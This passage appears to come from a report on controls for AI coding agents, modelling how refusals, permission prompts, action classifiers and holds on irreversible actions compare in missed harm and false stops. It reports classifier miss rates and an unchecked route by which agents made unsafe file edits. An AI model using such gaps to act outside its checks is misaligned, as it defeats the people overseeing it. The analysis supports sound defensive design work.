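Harm from agents can also be discovered late. OpenAI learned of the Australian Medicare breach in August, about two months after it happened. If OpenAI had introduced a new control in July, the breach should still have counted against the old arrangements.

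Recent months look better than they were because some of their harm is still undiscovered. A supplier can compare two periods fairly by counting, for each, only the harm discovered within a fixed time of the action, such as 90 days. This leaves out harm discovered later, so the supplier should also publish the full count by date of action and update it as more harm is discovered.

The other lesson from banking is to count losses in channels that the control doesn't cover, since some of the harm may have moved there. Suppose serious incidents in checked sessions fall from 20 to 10 after a supplier tightens its control, but incidents in sessions without checks rise from 5 to 12. Counting only the checked sessions would suggest that harm had halved, when the total had only fallen from 25 to 22.

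Some actions can also go unchecked within a checked session. In Ji and colleagues' test, 93 of the 253 actions that changed something were edits to files in the project folder, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. Of these edits, 51 were unsafe. The agents edited the file that listed the jobs or stored objects because the usual command was missing, not to evade the check.

### One million actions under four arrangements

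Combining these results gives a rough comparison of refusals with the later stops. Suppose an agent is about to take a million actions, 100 of them harmful, and all of a kind that would go to a prompt or a classifier. No study has measured all four arrangements on the same work, so the inputs come from different places:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 100 in a million | Assumed |
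| Harmful actions the agent declines by itself | 9.1% | Share of 682 risky tasks that an agent declined or paused in Wu and colleagues' test; assumed to apply to single actions |
| Harmless actions the agent declines | 1 in 10,000 | Assumed |
| Harmful actions a person rejects at a prompt | 13.6% | Anthropic's paid testers |
| Harmless actions a person rejects at a prompt | 3% | Rejection rate in real use of Claude Code; assumed to apply to harmless actions |
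| Harmful actions the classifier misses | 17% | Anthropic's launch figure |
| Harmless actions the classifier stops | 0.4% | Anthropic's launch figure |
| Harmful actions that are irreversible | 50% | Assumed |
| Harmless actions that are irreversible | 1% | Assumed |
| Held harmful actions that a check catches | 84.3% | Wu and colleagues' trial runs; assumed to apply to other checks |
| Held harmless actions that a check rejects | 1% | Wu and colleagues' trial runs; assumed to apply to other checks |

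Using the measured rates also assumes that they carry over to this agent and this work, and that the hold's check is as good at catching actions the classifier missed as any others. The hold applies to every irreversible action that the classifier has allowed. A false stop includes any harmless action that has to wait, even if it later goes ahead:

| Arrangement | Misses | False stops | Harmless actions finally rejected |
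|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals alone | 91 | 100 | 100 |
| Refusals and a prompt for every action | 79 | about 1,000,000 | 30,100 |
| Refusals and an action classifier | 15 | 4,100 | 4,100 |
| Refusals, a classifier and a hold on irreversible actions | 9 | 14,100 | 4,200 |

Refusals alone cause the fewest false stops but miss the most harm. The hold prevents 6 or 7 more harmful actions than the classifier alone, but delays about 10,000 more harmless ones. If each delay costs £5, the hold costs about £7,600 per harmful action prevented. That is worth paying to prevent the deletion of a customer database, but not to prevent an awkward email. If a narrower definition of "irreversible" covered only 0.1% of harmless actions and still caught the same harm, the cost would fall to about £760 per harmful action prevented.

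The number of harmful actions and the refusal rate are both very uncertain, but changing either estimate doesn't affect how the arrangements rank by number of misses. It raises or lowers the misses in the last three rows by the same proportion, and relying on refusals alone always results in the most misses.

The ranking depends on how well the classifier and the person recognise harm. At the 93% miss rate of Codex's checker on ambiguous requests, the classifier would miss 85 harmful actions, compared with 79 for prompts. At auto mode's 81% miss rate, it would miss 74, only slightly fewer than prompts. If people also caught 59.6% of harmful actions, as they did in Yan's study with plainly worded prompts, prompts would miss only 37, compared with 43 for the classifier and hold together. However, Yan's participants answered 18 prompts each, and nobody could stay that accurate over a million.

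Stating the scope of the task could help more than adding a hold. In Yang and colleagues' test, Claude Code's checker missed 8% of out-of-scope actions when the scope was stated. At that rate, the classifier would miss 7 harmful actions without any holds, although the user might have to answer a question or two before the work began.
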